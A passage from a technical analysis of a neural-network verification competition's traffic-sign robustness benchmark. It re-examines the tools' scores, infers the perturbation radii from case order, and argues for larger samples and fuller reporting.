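Despite these penalties, NeuralSAT may have been right that the networks were not robust, but supplied points that failed the check. It was credited with 31 violations in the early results, and α,β-CROWN found accepted counterexamples for 34 of the same 35 cases. In the other case, no tool had an accepted counterexample that could refute a proof, so NeuralSAT must have been penalised for reporting a violation without valid evidence.

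Postovan and Erașcu give a third set of numbers in their abstract, where they say that the tools handled between 6 and 36 of the 45 questions. They seem to have subtracted the penalties from the violations, since 7 − 1 is 6 and 39 − 3 is 36. But the points show that the violation counts already excluded the penalised answers. α,β-CROWN's −60 points, for instance, are 39 × 10 − 3 × 150. The range for the early results should have been 7 to 39, and the final results give 8 to 42 for the tools with accepted answers.

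In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, all without penalties. Marabou did not take part. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both found fewer violations than in 2023 on the same networks. This decline is not evidence that the networks are more robust than the 2023 results suggested, because the tools and their settings had changed, and the 2026 questions may have used other images, since the benchmark's generator picks them at random. Rejected counterexamples can't explain the decline, because each would have led to a penalty.

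No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties in 2023 or 2026. From the 2023 verdicts, between 0% and 6.7% of the properties hold; from α,β-CROWN's 2026 verdicts, between 0% and 20% do. These ranges combine results from three networks and five radii, so neither is a robust accuracy.

### Recovering the radii

The final 2023 report lists each tool's running time on each of the 45 cases, numbered 0 to 44, but not the network or the radius. Its "Result" column is also misleading because it shows UNSAT for nearly all the cases, including those for which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample. A reader who relied on that column would conclude that the networks are robust in almost all of them.

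The order of the cases nevertheless suggests which radius each one uses. If the cases are sorted by image and then by radius (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15), each block of five belongs to one image, and a tool should find violations more easily towards the end of a block, where the radii are larger.

The running times follow this pattern. Marabou found nothing in case 10, then took 47 seconds for case 11, 7 seconds for case 12 and less than 0.01 seconds each for cases 13 and 14. It found nothing in cases 40 and 41, then took 121, 21 and 1 seconds for cases 42 to 44. In two other blocks, it succeeded only in the last case. If the order within the blocks were random, a pattern this regular would occur less than one time in a thousand. α,β-CROWN left open cases 5 and 6, the first two of their block, and case 35, the first of another.

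On this reading, α,β-CROWN's verdicts at each radius were:

| ε | Images proved robust | Images with a counterexample | Open | Limits on the share of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0% to 22% |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0% to 11% |
| 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0% |

The table is inferred from the order of the cases and could be checked against the specification files. The results from Marabou and PyRAT do not narrow the ranges further, because neither tool found a violation that α,β-CROWN missed.

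The competition does not count a counterexample found at one radius as a counterexample at larger radii. PyRAT found one in case 26 but not in case 27, which on this reading uses the same image with a larger radius. A user who wants to measure robustness rather than compare tools can count case 27 as answered too.

The verdicts can also be summarised by the average maximal safe radius. Postovan and Erașcu cite the expected value of this radius over a test dataset as a definition of global robustness. If the reading of the cases is right, the radius is at most 1 for seven of the images, at most 3 for an eighth and at most 5 for the ninth. The average is then at most 15/9, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps between black and white. The lower bound on the average is zero because no tool proved robustness for any of the images.

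The same paper gives a stricter definition, under which a network is globally robust only if the label stays the same around every image. A single counterexample refutes that property at its radius and all larger ones. The average radius is more useful for comparing networks because it distinguishes a network that fails on a few images from one that fails on most.

### Why there were no proofs

The lack of proofs could mean that the networks are fragile, that the verifiers' bounds are too loose for sign activations, or that the radii are too large. The 2023 verdicts allow a partial test of these explanations.

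Most of the proofs are missing because the networks are fragile. No sound tool can prove a property that has a counterexample, so at most three of the 45 properties in 2023 were provable. The tools proved none, but with so few provable properties, this result gives very little evidence of how well they can prove robustness of binarised networks in general.

Large radii only partly explain the counterexamples. At ε = 5 and above, every image apparently had one, so robustness could not have been proved for any of these 27 questions. But α,β-CROWN also found counterexamples for seven of the nine images at ε = 1, the smallest radius that allows any change to an image with whole-number pixel values. Some of these counterexamples may contain fractional pixel values, however, and rounding those could restore the correct label. The published table does not show how many would still be misclassified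 after rounding.

Loose bounds could matter only for the three open cases, where the network may be robust but the bounds too loose to prove it. Attacks on binarised networks often miss counterexamples, so the open cases may instead have some that the tools didn't find. The verdicts don't show which explanation is correct.

A mistake in the specification files could make the networks look more fragile than they are. If a file uses the dataset's label for an image that the network misclassifies, the original image is itself a counterexample at every radius. In cases 0 to 4, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT all found violations within about two seconds. Misclassified images would be expected to produce such quick results, but correctly classified images close to the decision boundary could too. Given the networks' accuracies, it is more likely than not that at least one of the nine images is misclassified.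 Running each network on its original images would show whether it assigns them the labels named in the files.

More computing time would probably not change α,β-CROWN's results much. It typically needed only two to three seconds to find a violation, so if a search fails, another hour may not help. Marabou is more likely to benefit, since it took 276 seconds to find one of its violations. Postovan and Erașcu planned to investigate whether a limit above 480 seconds would help the tools.

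### What nine images cannot show

The benchmark has 45 questions but only nine images, three for each network. The five questions about each image are closely related, so together the 45 questions provide much less evidence than 45 unrelated ones would.

Three images are too few to estimate a network's robustness accurately. If 63% of the network's test images were robust, a verifier would still find counterexamples for all three images in a random sample about one time in twenty. Such a result makes a very high robust accuracy unlikely, but it is compatible with a robust accuracy anywhere from zero to more than half.

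Nine images can also represent at most nine of the 43 classes. They can't show whether the network confuses speed limits more easily than warning signs, or whether dark and blurred photographs are more vulnerable than clear ones. They can't show which of the three networks is most robust either, especially since each network received different images. A comparison would be more precise if all three networks received the same photographs, resized for each.

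A larger study is feasible. Estimating a share to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence takes at most about 1,070 random images. If seven in nine questions take three seconds and the others run for the full 480 seconds, testing one network at one radius takes about 32 hours on one machine. The unresolved questions would still leave a wide range of possible values for the share, but the sampling error would be small.

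The competition's six-hour limit would also allow more images if each question had less time. At 30 seconds per question, it would allow 720 questions, or 240 images per network at a single radius. α,β-CROWN would probably still find nearly all the violations it can find. But Marabou, which is slower, would have missed several of the violations it found in 2023, and difficult proofs would become even less likely.

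### What a useful report would state

A figure for robustness is hard to interpret without the conditions behind it. For a traffic-sign classifier, a report should give at least the following information:

- how the images were chosen, how many there were, and whether the sample included images that the network misclassifies
- the radius in pixel steps, whether pixel values may be fractional, and whether the ranges stop at 0 and 255
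- the numbers of proved, violated and open cases for each network and radius
- the tool's version and settings, the hardware, and the time limit per question
- how the counterexamples were checked, and where readers can find them

Counts for each network and radius matter because an engineer cannot tell from a total such as "42 of 45 violated" whether the network fails after a change of one step or only after a change of 15. The table of 2023 running times would show this if it had two more columns.

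The version matters because a tool can change a great deal while keeping its name. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the α,β-CROWN team's description of a procedure, added in 2025, that more than halved the running time in one application, verifying the stability of control systems. The competition reports are a good model because they link to each tool's submitted code, usually with the exact version, and list the hardware and required licences. According to the 2023 report, α,β-CROWN needed a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi on what appears to be the traffic-sign benchmark, so anyone without that licence might get different results.

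Publishing the counterexamples lets others confirm the upper limit on robust accuracy. The lower limit has no equally simple check. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to produce proofs for their UNSAT verdicts as a longer-term goal of the competition. Until then, evaluators can make the lower limit more credible by running a second, independently developed verifier on the same questions and reporting how many both tools found UNSAT.

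Regulated industries require more evidence than a single percentage. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment maker, contributed a benchmark to the competition. In its description of the benchmark, which Brix and colleagues reproduce, the company says that machine-learning products need high-assurance design and verification to be approved for safety-critical aircraft functions. It calls assessing correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions, and refers to its 2023 report with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on the use of formal methods. The benchmark is for a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components. It includes robustness around individual inputs, and also requires the prediction to move in the right direction when an input changes and to stay within an expected range under given conditions.

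A traffic-sign classifier could have similar requirements based on what the car does with each label. A report could list the proved, violated and open cases separately for the most dangerous confusions, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. The specification for each pair needs only one output condition, that the dangerous class scores at least as high as the correct one. A network that fails the general robustness question at ε = 1 might still pass this narrower one. None of the 45 benchmark questions tests the narrower one.
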